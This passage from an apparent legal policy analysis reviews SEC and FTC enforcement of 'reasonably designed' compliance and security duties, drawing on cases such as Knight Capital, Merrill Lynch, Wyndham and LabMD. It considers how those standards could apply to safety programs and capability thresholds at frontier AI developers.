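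A much larger penalty followed in January 2025, against the hedge fund manager Two Sigma, which invests using computer models. The SEC found that by March 2019 employees had identified weaknesses that could let those models harm clients' returns. Two Sigma did not fix them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and paid $90 million in penalties, which also covered a failure to supervise the employee and a breach of whistleblower protections. Of these cases, this is the closest to what a frontier developer might face, because the firm took more than four years to fix weaknesses that its own staff had found in its models.

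Other firms describe a control they do not operate. The SEC alleged that the brokerage Virtu Americas told customers that internal barriers protected information about their trades, when almost any employee could see it. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations but Walks Away* (2025), Virtu paid $2.5 million in December 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC sued under a separate statute that requires brokers to have policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of such information. It dropped its fraud claims over the same conduct but kept the policy claim.

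The SEC has also penalised firms that ignored its examiners. In 2013 Modern Portfolio Management and its two owners paid $175,000 after the firm failed to complete annual reviews and correct other problems that examiners had warned it about. Understaffing can also be a breach. In 2015 Pekin Singer Strauss Asset Management paid $150,000, partly because it had given its compliance officer too little time and help, although he had asked for more. These orders concern small firms and fairly small sums, but they make the standard easier to apply, because an outsider can check whether a company answered a warning or filled a post without having to decide how safe its products are.

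The SEC has sometimes applied the rule beyond its wording, which covers only violations of the Advisers Act. In 2020 it used the rule against First Western Capital Management, which had bought restricted securities for clients who were ineligible to hold them under a different statute. The law firm Stradley Ronon (2020) called the order a significant expansion of the rule's reach. First Western settled, so no court ruled on whether the SEC was right.

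### Two related tests

Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act sets a similar standard in different words. It lets the SEC sanction a brokerage for failing to reasonably supervise someone who breaks securities law. To use the section's defense, the brokerage must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that "would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect, insofar as practicable," the violation. It must also have carried out its own duties under those procedures, without reasonable cause to believe that people were disregarding them.

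This defense resembles the compliance rule, but it matters only after an employee has committed a violation, whereas the SEC can use the compliance rule even when nobody has. Under the second condition, a manager who learns that traders are bypassing a control and does nothing loses the defense, however well the firm designed the control. A similar clause for AI would protect a developer whose employee secretly disabled a safeguard, but not one whose managers knew that teams were skipping safety tests to meet a launch date.

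Public companies must keep accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" that, among other things, nobody uses company assets without authorisation. Section 13(b)(7) of the same Act defines the phrase as the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs." A company therefore doesn't have to spend $1 million to prevent $10,000 of petty theft, because no sensible person would do so with their own money.

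The definition suits accounting because most of the losses from bad controls fall on the company and its shareholders, but it would suit catastrophic risk badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would cost the public $10 trillion and that the developer could lose at most its own value of $1 trillion. A prudent official who considered only the company's affairs would ignore nine-tenths of the harm when deciding how much to spend on preventing it. A legislature that borrowed this language for AI would have to change it so that the official also considers the public's losses.

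### What courts have decided

Courts have interpreted the compliance rule in few contested cases, and *Ambassador* is the most useful. The SEC had to prove that the firm lacked adequate written policies and was at least negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. The SEC did not have to prove that anyone intended to break the law or knew that the policies were inadequate.

Gallagher thought the negligence was clear enough to decide without a trial. The owners knew they needed written policies and annual reviews. Their compliance officer had read another firm's manual, with detailed policies on choosing between versions of a mutual fund, but adopted nothing similar. The owners argued that they had relied on compliance consultants, but Gallagher rejected this because they had not asked the consultants to review the manual between 2012 and 2018. Proskauer's *Asserting Reliance on Compliance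 Consultants as a Defense* describes another case in which the judge let the jury hear similar evidence about consultants, and the jury still found for the SEC on every claim. A developer that hires an outside evaluator could expect the same defense to fail if it never asked the evaluator about the risk in question.

Judge Gallagher held Ambassador liable for its inadequate policies without deciding whether it had cheated its clients. The SEC had said in 2003 that the rule would allow this. The firm argued that clients had agreed to the fees in exchange for lower charges elsewhere, and its disclosures were just clear enough that a jury might have believed that argument. But even clients who had agreed would have needed the firm to choose fairly among funds, and the rule required a policy to guide those choices.

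Ambassador also argued that the SEC had never issued a specific rule against its practices. On the claim that the firm had breached its duties to clients, Gallagher answered that those duties came from the statute itself and bound advisers even if the SEC had not restated them in a rule. The SEC's instructions for writing disclosures did not give the firm a safe harbor either, because the SEC had warned that following them might not be enough. An AI developer that followed all of a regulator's guidance could be in the same position unless the statute expressly made the guidance a safe harbor.

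Such victories can be overturned on appeal, as happened in a larger case. The SEC accused Commonwealth Equity Services of poorly disclosing payments it received when clients bought certain mutual funds, and added a claim under the compliance rule. The judge ruled for the SEC without a trial and ordered the firm to pay about $93 million, including a $6.5 million penalty. An appeals court set the judgment aside in April 2025, in an opinion by Lynch (2025), *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Commonwealth Equity Services, LLC*. Holland & Knight (2025) read the decision as holding that a jury should usually decide whether a disclosure would have mattered to investors. By July the two sides were discussing a settlement.

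The two cases suggest that a judge will be willing to rule on a firm's conduct without a trial when the key facts are undisputed. Ambassador's manual had nothing on the relevant subject, and its compliance officer admitted this, whereas the parties in *Commonwealth* disagreed about what clients would have cared about. A dispute over whether a developer's safeguards were strong enough would probably look more like *Commonwealth*, and would go to a jury wherever the defendant has a right to one. Defendants facing SEC fraud penalties have had that right since the Supreme Court's *Jarkesy* decision in 2024.

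### SolarWinds and the limits of borrowed authority

The SEC had less success when it tried to enforce cybersecurity through an accounting statute. In 2020 SolarWinds, which sells network-management software, disclosed that attackers had planted a vulnerability in a product that up to 18,000 customers may have installed. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security. It claimed, among other things, that weak passwords and similar failings breached the requirement to keep internal accounting controls, because those controls must ensure that people can access company assets only with management's permission.

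Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed this claim in July 2024. A&O Shearman's *Judge Dismisses Most Of SEC's Suit Against An IT Management Software Company* (2024) explains that he held that the word "accounting" limits the statute to controls over a company's financial records. Nobody would naturally call a badly chosen password an accounting problem. The SEC argued that it needed the authority to police cybersecurity, but the judge found no support for its reading in the statute's text, history or purpose. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already objected to the theory in another case. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024) quotes their complaint that the agency was using the provision as a "Swiss Army Statute" to impose whatever policies it thought prudent. Peirce did not oppose compliance duties as such, and two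 decades earlier, as a staff lawyer, she had been a contact for the rule on advisers' policies.

The ruling limits which systems the accounting statute covers but barely addresses how good a covered system must be. The compliance rule has no such restriction, so the ruling does not undermine it. However, the SEC could hardly use the accounting provision against an AI developer that failed to protect its model weights, even though they are valuable. To enforce reasonable safety programs, a regulator therefore needs a statute that mentions safety.

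Another part of the decision bears more directly on adequacy. The SEC argued that SolarWinds lacked proper controls for deciding what to disclose, because staff had underrated the seriousness of two earlier security incidents and so did not send them to senior executives. A&O Shearman reports that Engelmayer found the company's response plan capable of getting the right information to the right people, and held that errors in applying a system do not show that its design is deficient. An AI developer could make the same argument if its staff misjudged one warning sign under an otherwise sound procedure. The argument would be weaker if staff kept making the same mistake and nobody revised the procedure.

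The one fraud claim that survived concerned a statement on the company's website that described its security as much better than the SEC alleged it was. The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025. But the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) reports that the SEC dropped the whole case in November, on the sole condition that the defendants waive any claims against the government arising from the litigation. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) described the dismissal as an exercise of discretion that did not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. The dismissal was permanent, so no appeals court will review Engelmayer's reading in this case.

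### Whether settlements make law

Critics can fairly object that most of this "law" consists of settlements. The SEC writes the order, the firm usually neither admits nor denies its findings, and no judge decides whether the SEC's view of "reasonably designed" is correct. A firm may settle even when the SEC's case is weak, because a trial would cost more than the penalty. In June 2024 the communications company R.R. Donnelley paid $2.125 million to settle charges over its slow response to a ransomware attack. Those charges included the same accounting theory, which Engelmayer rejected a month later.

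Although the statute that the SEC used against Virtu dates from 1988, lawyers for both sides told the judge in 2024 that they knew of no cases on point. The judge let the claim proceed, but the parties settled before anyone had to prove what a reasonable policy would have been.

The SEC also abandoned a case that might have produced an answer. In December 2024, it sued a hedge fund over its policies for handling confidential information about Puerto Rican bonds (SEC, *Silver Point Capital, L.P*, 2024), but moved to drop the suit about three months later. The fund said the claims had "absolutely no basis in the evidence or the law" (Hedgeweek, *SEC moves to dismiss Silver Point lawsuit*, 2025).

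Defenders of the settlements reply that *Silver Point* was an unusual case. Dean and Burton, in *Why a Rare SEC Dismissal May Not Reflect a New Approach*, point out that its central figure was a practising lawyer with his own professional duties of confidentiality. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Action Against Hedge Fund Manager Over Safeguarding Confidential Information* adds that he had held much of the evidence and had died. It also notes that another manager settled similar charges in September 2024. Dean and Burton go too far in calling the earlier settlements "still good law", because a settlement binds only the parties to it. But other firms can learn from settlements what the SEC is likely to charge, and a compliance officer can use them to argue for a bigger budget.

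In *Ambassador*, a court applied the compliance rule and found a breach on grounds that the settled orders also use. The SEC also adopted the rule after public comment, under a statute that lets it write rules to prevent fraud by advisers, so it did not have to rely on authority granted for another purpose, as it did in *SolarWinds*. But *Ambassador* was an easy case, because the manual did not address an obvious conflict of interest and the judge could compare it with duties to clients that courts had defined over decades. Courts have given much less guidance on whether policies that address the right risk are strong enough, which is the question a frontier developer's safety program would raise most often.

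Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. The National Law Review observes that under Paul Atkins, who became chairman in April 2025, the SEC has often avoided cases about policies in favour of traditional fraud cases, although it still collected $2.5 million from Virtu. Snell & Wilmer's *Atkins SEC Continues Negligence-Based Enforcement Under Advisers Act Rule 206(4)-8* found some continuity in a September 2025 case under a neighbouring rule, which also required only negligence. An agency that develops a standard mainly through settlements can change what the standard means in practice by bringing different cases, without amending the rule.

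## Limits a firm sets for itself: the rules on automated trading

Another SEC rule, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), comes closer to showing how strong a control must be, because it makes firms set their own numerical limits. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to stock exchanges. Each broker chooses how large an order it will let through and how much money it will put at risk, much as a frontier developer chooses its own capability thresholds. The SEC then judges whether the broker's limits are reasonable.

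### What the rule requires

By 2010, computers were placing many of the orders for US shares, and some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, gives the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

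The rule requires a broker to maintain controls and procedures "reasonably designed to manage the financial, regulatory, and other risks" of its access to the market. The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and reject any order that would exceed either limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. For example, a clerk who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 might type 2 shares at $2,000.

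The rule doesn't set the amount of any limit. The SEC expects a broker to study each customer's business, finances and trading patterns, record how it chose the limit, and keep checking that the limit still fits. A broker for small investors may reasonably choose different controls from a broker for high-speed traders. Some firms complained about a requirement to set narrower limits "where appropriate", such as a limit for a single stock or industry. One called the requirement vague and feared the SEC would later penalise brokers for not having set such limits. The SEC kept the wording to give brokers flexibility.

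The SEC was much stricter about how the limits operate. The check must be automatic and happen before an order reaches the exchange. Some firms asked to count only completed trades towards the limit, but the SEC refused because a fast program can build up a huge exposure before anyone adds up the trades. Brokers must count orders as they send them, although they may give less weight to orders that are unlikely to result in trades if they use a reasonable model and monitor its accuracy.

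The broker itself must also control its financial limits. It can buy the software from an independent supplier but not from the customer whose orders the software checks, because customers would then "in effect, police themselves."

At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls are effective, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Several firms asked the SEC to accept the signature of a compliance officer or an outside firm, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive. This makes the rule stricter than the general compliance rule for investment advisers, under which a firm only has to name a compliance officer.

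### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest brokers in the country, accounting for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million in one morning.

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to launch a program for small investors' orders. To take part, Knight wrote new code for its router, the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. It also reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

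Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. One of its technicians missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. At about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled." It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

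When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. While the router kept trading, staff searched for the fault and removed the new code from the seven good servers, which switched on Power Peg there too. Over 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in that time and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors traded at distorted prices.

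The SEC found that Knight had been violating the rule since July 2011, when brokers first had to comply with it. The table lists the faults the SEC identified.

| What Knight lacked | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Nothing in the router detected that 212 orders had become millions |
| A procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally | The router kept trading while staff looked for the fault |
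| A capital limit for the whole firm that blocked orders automatically | The account that received the trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders |
| A risk monitor connected to order entry | The monitor showed positions only after the trades, sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high |
| A written procedure for installing router code, with a check by a second person | One technician's omission went unnoticed |
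| A requirement to retest old code after changing it | Nobody learned that Power Peg could no longer stop itself |
| A way to feed error emails into system monitoring | Staff missed 97 chances to find the fault before trading began |
| Guidance on responding to incidents, including when to disconnect | Staff experimented on a live system and made the problem worse |
| A complete written description of its controls | Reviewers spent their time correcting the document before they could evaluate anything |
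| Reviews that considered what could go wrong | Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider a router failure |
| A valid certification from the chief executive | He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply |

Knight already used some of the safeguards that its router lacked. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. These practices weaken the objection that the SEC simply worked backwards from the loss. The SEC could see from them that the router should have had similar protection, without needing its own theory of software engineering.

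Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used weekend test data to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC treated this narrow response as part of the breach.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the firm had already lost. Although the rule applied before the accident, the SEC brought no case under it until this one, more than a year after the rule took effect.

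### Merrill Lynch

Knight's main limits were missing or disconnected. Merrill Lynch had working limits, but they were too high to stop most mistakes. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Merrill's system would therefore block a mistaken order only if it exceeded 63 days' normal trading.

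Senior business-unit managers at Merrill Lynch chose many of the limits, according to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, an account of the SEC's order on the law blog SEC Actions. These managers had a reason to set the limits high, because the limits could block their own units' trades. In one unit, the limits ranged from 5 million to 25 million shares per order.

In April 2013 Merrill used the wrong trading program for a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99 percent in under two seconds. The lowest of those share limits was 13 times the size of the order, too high to block it. The SEC counted at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

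The stock exchanges brought their own case. ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), from the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange, reports that Merrill had asked exchanges to cancel clearly mistaken trades more than 200 times in about three years. The exchanges found that some desks' limits were too high to be reasonable "without additional erroneous order controls," but they did not condemn high limits in all circumstances.

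One of their examples shows why the other controls mattered. In May 2013 a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko in the last minute of the trading day. Worried that part of the order had stuck in the system, the trader entered another for 150,000 shares and chose an aggressive trading strategy. The price fell from $90.24 to $0.01. The first order was only about 12 percent of Anadarko's average daily volume, so only a fairly tight size limit would have blocked it. A price check might have worked better, and the exchanges found that some Merrill desks had missed the 2011 deadline for introducing one.

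After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, which suggests that it could run the same business with a limit 500 times lower. The cut does not prove that the old figure was unreasonable, because a firm may tighten its limits just to please an investigator.

Merrill had reviewed its controls periodically. SEC Actions explains that the reviews confirmed the controls were working as expected but did not consider whether such high limits could be effective. Lofchie's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations* (2016) quotes the SEC's conclusion that Merrill had set the limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective." The firm paid $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

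Merrill's case shows what an adequacy requirement adds to a duty to keep one's own promises. Merrill's 5-million-share limit itself violated the Market Access Rule. But under a law like California's SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, a firm in Merrill's position could have complied by publishing that limit and blocking every larger order.

### How to judge a self-set limit

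These cases suggest a method for inspectors when the law does not set a number. The inspector first compares the limit with the firm's ordinary activity, as the SEC did with the stock that traded 79,000 shares a day. The inspector then checks whether the limit would have stopped past mistakes, including those that did little damage. If it would not, the inspector looks for another control that would, and asks whether the firm could have operated with a lower limit. The inspector must also check what happens when someone exceeds the limit, because at Knight nothing happened.

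Examiners now also look for brokers' written reasons for their limits. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the industry body that supervises US brokers, criticises firms that could not document why their limits were reasonable, and those that set limits without considering their business model or how many shares are usually available to trade. Other firms excluded certain types of order from their checks, or let an exchange set their limits.

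FINRA pays particular attention to temporary changes to limits. A broker may need to raise a customer's limit for an afternoon, but someone should approve the increase, record the reason and make sure the limit goes back down afterward. Otherwise the firm can keep a strict limit on paper and raise it whenever it would block a profitable order. A frontier developer could similarly relax a capability threshold the week before a release.

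FINRA also recommends testing limits against hypothetical cases, such as a large order in a stock that few people trade. Such tests let an inspector find a useless limit before it fails. A broker can run one in an afternoon by sending a dummy order for 5 million shares and checking whether its system blocks the order.

### Regulation SCI and its safe harbor

Exchanges have a similar duty for their own computer systems. Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) replaced two policy statements that the SEC had issued in 1989 and 1991. It requires written policies "reasonably designed to ensure" that systems have enough capacity, resilience and security, among other qualities. The SEC acknowledged, as it had with advisers' policies, that no measure could prevent every failure.

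Regulation SCI gives firms more certainty than the Market Access Rule because it sets some numerical targets and contains a safe harbor. BakerHostetler's *SEC Adopts Rules to Improve Systems Compliance and Integrity* explains that exchanges' plans must aim to restore critical systems within two hours of a widespread disruption and trading by the next business day. Under the safe harbor, an exchange's policies count as reasonably designed if they are consistent with current industry standards. Those standards must be widely available to technology staff in the financial sector and come from an authoritative body, so an exchange cannot write its own.

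A separate safe harbor protects employees from liability for helping their firm break the regulation's rules on systems compliance. One condition, according to the eCFR, is that they reasonably carried out the duties the firm's policies gave them. A similar clause could reassure a developer's safety staff, who might otherwise worry that taking responsibility for a control would make them personally liable if it failed.

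The value of a safe harbor depends on the standards behind it. An AI law could draw on existing computer security standards for protecting model weights from theft, but no body of practice is nearly as mature for deciding when a model contains too much information about making pathogens. If developers dominated the body that wrote the first standard, they could agree on thresholds as generous as Merrill's and, through the safe harbor, make them lawful for everyone.

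### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The lessons from Knight carry over well to AI, because most of them do not depend on measuring danger. An inspector can find out whether a failed safety test blocks a release or only produces a report. An inspector can also check whether a monitor can stop AI agents or only sends a message that an engineer may read the next morning. The SEC required automatic blocks because of the speed of automated trading, and that reason applies equally to software agents that act faster than people can review their work.

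The reasoning in Merrill's case is harder to apply to AI developers. The size of an order and the previous day's trading volume are both exact figures, so anyone can compare them, but a developer infers dangerous capability from tests. Suppose its framework requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 80 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That threshold could be as useless as a 5-million-share limit, but there is no equivalent of daily trading volume to check it against. A regulator would need to know the score at which a model can really help someone make a weapon, and experts may disagree about that. A low score may also mean only that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

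A regulator could still prove its case in extreme situations. If a model had seriously helped an attacker while scoring well below the developer's threshold, the threshold would be open to the same criticism as Merrill's limits. But such proof depends on incidents having occurred. Merrill's mistakes caused at least 15 disruptions and 200 requests to cancel trades, and Knight's fault appeared within minutes of the market opening. A regulator concerned with mass-casualty events cannot wait for them to accumulate. It would have to learn from smaller failures, comparable to Knight's $7.5 million loss in 2011, and it would hear about those only if developers had to report them.

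Trading mistakes are also easier to undo. The exchanges cancelled every Anadarko trade at or below $87.56, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. Knight had a strong financial reason to control its router, since the losses were its own, yet it did not have a second person check one technician's work. A developer would have less reason to set a strict limit because most of the harm would fall on others, and a penalty the size of Merrill's would do little to change that.

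## Reasonable security in data protection law

Regulators have enforced duties of "reasonable" or "appropriate" data security for about two decades, even though security, like AI safety, cannot be measured as exactly as a broker can measure an order for shares. Attackers look for whatever weakness remains, and a company that goes a year without a breach may have good defences or good luck. Courts have had to decide how much warning a company is entitled to, how precise a regulator's order must be, and which side has to prove that a safeguard was good enough.

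### How the FTC found a duty of security in the word "unfair"

The United States has no general data security statute, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban on deception covers companies that break their own security promises, much as California's SB 53 covers AI developers that ignore their own frameworks. The ban on unfairness can require adequate security regardless of what the company has promised.

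Congress left "unfair" undefined in 1914 because it expected businesses to invent new abuses faster than it could list them. The FTC later read the word too broadly, and in 1978 it tried to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly on the ground that such advertising was immoral. As the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) recounts, Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. The FTC narrowed its definition in 1980, and Congress added the narrower test to the FTC Act in 1994.

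Under that test, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A hotel guest whose card number is stored on a badly protected server clearly cannot reasonably avoid the injury, since guests cannot inspect the server before they book. The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before anyone steals the number.

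Courts read the third condition as comparing the costs and benefits of one level of security with those of a stronger one. A hotel chain that doesn't install a cheap and effective firewall therefore fails the test, however much its booking system benefits guests overall. The FRONTIER Act compares total benefit with total risk, so its test would not catch that omission.

### Wyndham and fair notice

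The FTC began bringing unfairness cases over weak security in 2005. Nearly all of them ended in settlements, but the hotel company Wyndham contested its case in court. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, summarized the FTC's allegations in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Hackers allegedly broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took card details from more than 619,000 consumers and ran up at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC also alleged that Wyndham let its hotels store card numbers in readable text, and that one hotel used "micros" as both the username and password for remote access. After the first attack, Wyndham allegedly did not watch for the software the hackers had used, and they used it again the next year, undetected for about two months.

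Wyndham argued that a business cannot treat its customers unfairly when the business itself is the victim of a crime. It warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The judges replied that a supermarket that left so many peels on the floor that 619,000 customers fell should hardly be immune from liability.

Wyndham's more serious argument was about fair notice, the constitutional principle that the government may punish people only if the law made clear what it required. The FTC had never issued a rule on which security measures Section 5 requires, and Wyndham said it was entitled to know them with "ascertainable certainty", a phrase from earlier cases.

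The court held that this strict test applies when judges defer to an agency's reading of a statute or regulation, because an agency may choose a more demanding reading than a judge would, and may change it after an election. But Wyndham had repeatedly insisted that no FTC interpretation deserved deference, so the judges would interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. A civil statute that regulates business requires little notice, and a company has enough if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. The court accepted that there would be close cases, and held that the Constitution does not require a law to eliminate them.

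Wyndham's was not a close case on the facts alleged. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points and did not encrypt some customer files, not merely that its firewalls and encryption were weak. The court added that after the second attack, at the latest, Wyndham should have realised that a judge might find its security inadequate.

Published material also counted against Wyndham. An FTC guidebook from 2007 recommended firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to breaches. The FTC's 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor, made five sets of allegations, and each had a close counterpart in the complaint against Wyndham. But the judges had doubts about expecting companies to read such documents. When they asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult its complaints for guidance, its lawyer could offer no examples. An AI regulator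 could avoid this problem by announcing in advance which documents it expects developers to read.

The decision allowed the case to proceed, but the parties settled that December, so no court ruled on whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable. The fair notice ruling may matter more now, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Judges will more often interpret a statute for themselves, so the lower bar for fair notice may apply more often. A developer accused of breaching a statutory duty to have a "reasonably designed" safety program would therefore have a weak fair notice defense if it had run no tests for a danger that its own framework listed. Its defense would be stronger if the agency had interpreted its own regulations to require a safeguard that nobody had mentioned before.

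### LabMD and the order that nobody could enforce

Three years after *Wyndham*, the FTC lost a case to LabMD, a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer, because the agency's order was too vague. Around 2005, against company policy, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people, including social security numbers and codes for medical tests. A security firm called Tiversa downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading online. When LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

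LabMD already had firewalls, antivirus software, password controls and staff training. The FTC argued that these measures, taken together, fell short. An administrative judge found no likely injury and dismissed the case, but the commissioners reversed that decision in 2016. They ordered LabMD to run a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards suited to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The order was to last at least twenty years, although LabMD had already stopped operating.

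The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, struck down the order in June 2018 because of the problems that would arise if the FTC tried to enforce it. The court traced the FTC's standard to the law of negligence and assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's careless security was an unfair practice. TeachPrivacy, a blog run by the law professor Daniel Solove, noted that this assumption let the court avoid an apparent conflict with *Wyndham*.

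The court imagined the FTC telling a judge that LabMD's program lacks some measure, *x*, and is therefore not reasonably designed. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need *x*, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The order does not mention *x*, so the judge has no way to choose between them. The FTC therefore could not prove contempt by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities that applies in most civil cases. If the judge ordered LabMD to add *x* anyway, the FTC could return later to demand *y*, and then *z*, and the judge would end up helping to manage the company. Each violation could cost LabMD up to $41,484, and a continuing violation could cost that much every day.

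The court suggested that the FTC could have written a workable order by confining its case to LimeWire and requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

This reasoning is somewhat odd, because judges and juries in negligence cases regularly choose between rival experts. The court would answer that a negligence verdict compensates someone for past carelessness, whereas contempt punishes a party for disobeying a command, so the command has to come first. That distinction is fair, but the court's example assumes that reasonable experts disagree. If LabMD had set up no security program at all, no expert could have said that it had obeyed the order, yet the court's ruling would still leave the FTC without a remedy.

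Together, the two cases let a legislature impose a broad duty, but they require a regulator to be specific when it orders a particular company to change. A regulator that found a developer's safety program inadequate would have to order specific changes, such as testing for a named capability or stopping agents from running when their monitor is offline. An order simply to adopt an adequate program might not survive a court challenge. To write a specific order, the regulator's staff would need to understand the program well enough to identify what is missing.

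### More specific orders

The FTC changed its orders within about a year. In a January 2020 blog post, it said that seven orders from 2019 kept the general duty to run a security program but added safeguards aimed at the faults alleged in each complaint, such as encryption or a system for installing software updates. The orders also required senior officers to certify compliance every year and gave the agency power to reject an outside assessor every two years. *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (Meal, Visser and colleagues, 2020) argues that the changes did not make the orders better. Meal had been one of Wyndham's lawyers.

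The recent case of Illuminate Education, which sells software that schools use to store student records, shows how far the practice has moved. According to the FTC, a hacker accessed the data of 10.1 million students, including health information, almost two years after a contractor warned the company about many weaknesses. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* adds that Illuminate stored students' information in plain text until January 2022.

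The FTC's final order in *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.*, dated 5 June 2026, requires a program that "protects" student data. It omits the words "reasonably designed" that appeared in LabMD's order and sets minimum requirements for the program. Illuminate must encrypt its databases. Its staff must log in with a second form of identification that resists phishing, which rules out codes sent by text message. The company must scan its network for vulnerabilities every four months, hire people to try to break in every year, and cut off employees' access within 30 days after they stop needing it. An inspector can check each of these requirements without deciding what is reasonable.

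The order also aims to prevent assessors from simply believing the client. Assessors may not rely mainly on statements by management. They must identify the evidence they examined, explain why it was sufficient, and state how many hours each team member worked. They may not withhold their documents from the FTC on grounds of confidentiality or legal privilege. An FTC official approves each assessor.

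Other parts of the order still use broad language. Illuminate must have "properly configured" firewalls and fix serious vulnerabilities in a "timely" way. If the FTC tried to punish a breach of those provisions alone, Illuminate could repeat LabMD's argument. But the FTC would seldom need to rely on them alone, because a company with poor security will probably also have missed a scan or left a database unencrypted.

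Specific requirements also have drawbacks. The order lasts ten years, and some of the controls it requires will become outdated. For logins, the FTC addressed this by letting Illuminate use another method that is at least as secure, if the FTC approves it in writing. An order against an AI developer would need many more clauses like this, because safeguards for models change faster than login methods. The biggest limitation is that the FTC wrote its list after the breach, based on the faults the breach had exposed. The list also binds only Illuminate.

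### A named control can be too weak

Requiring a control does little if the law does not specify how well the control must work. In January 2021 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out a $4,348,000 penalty against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had fined the hospital after a laptop was stolen and two portable drives went missing. The three devices were unencrypted and held information on more than 33,000 people, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center*.

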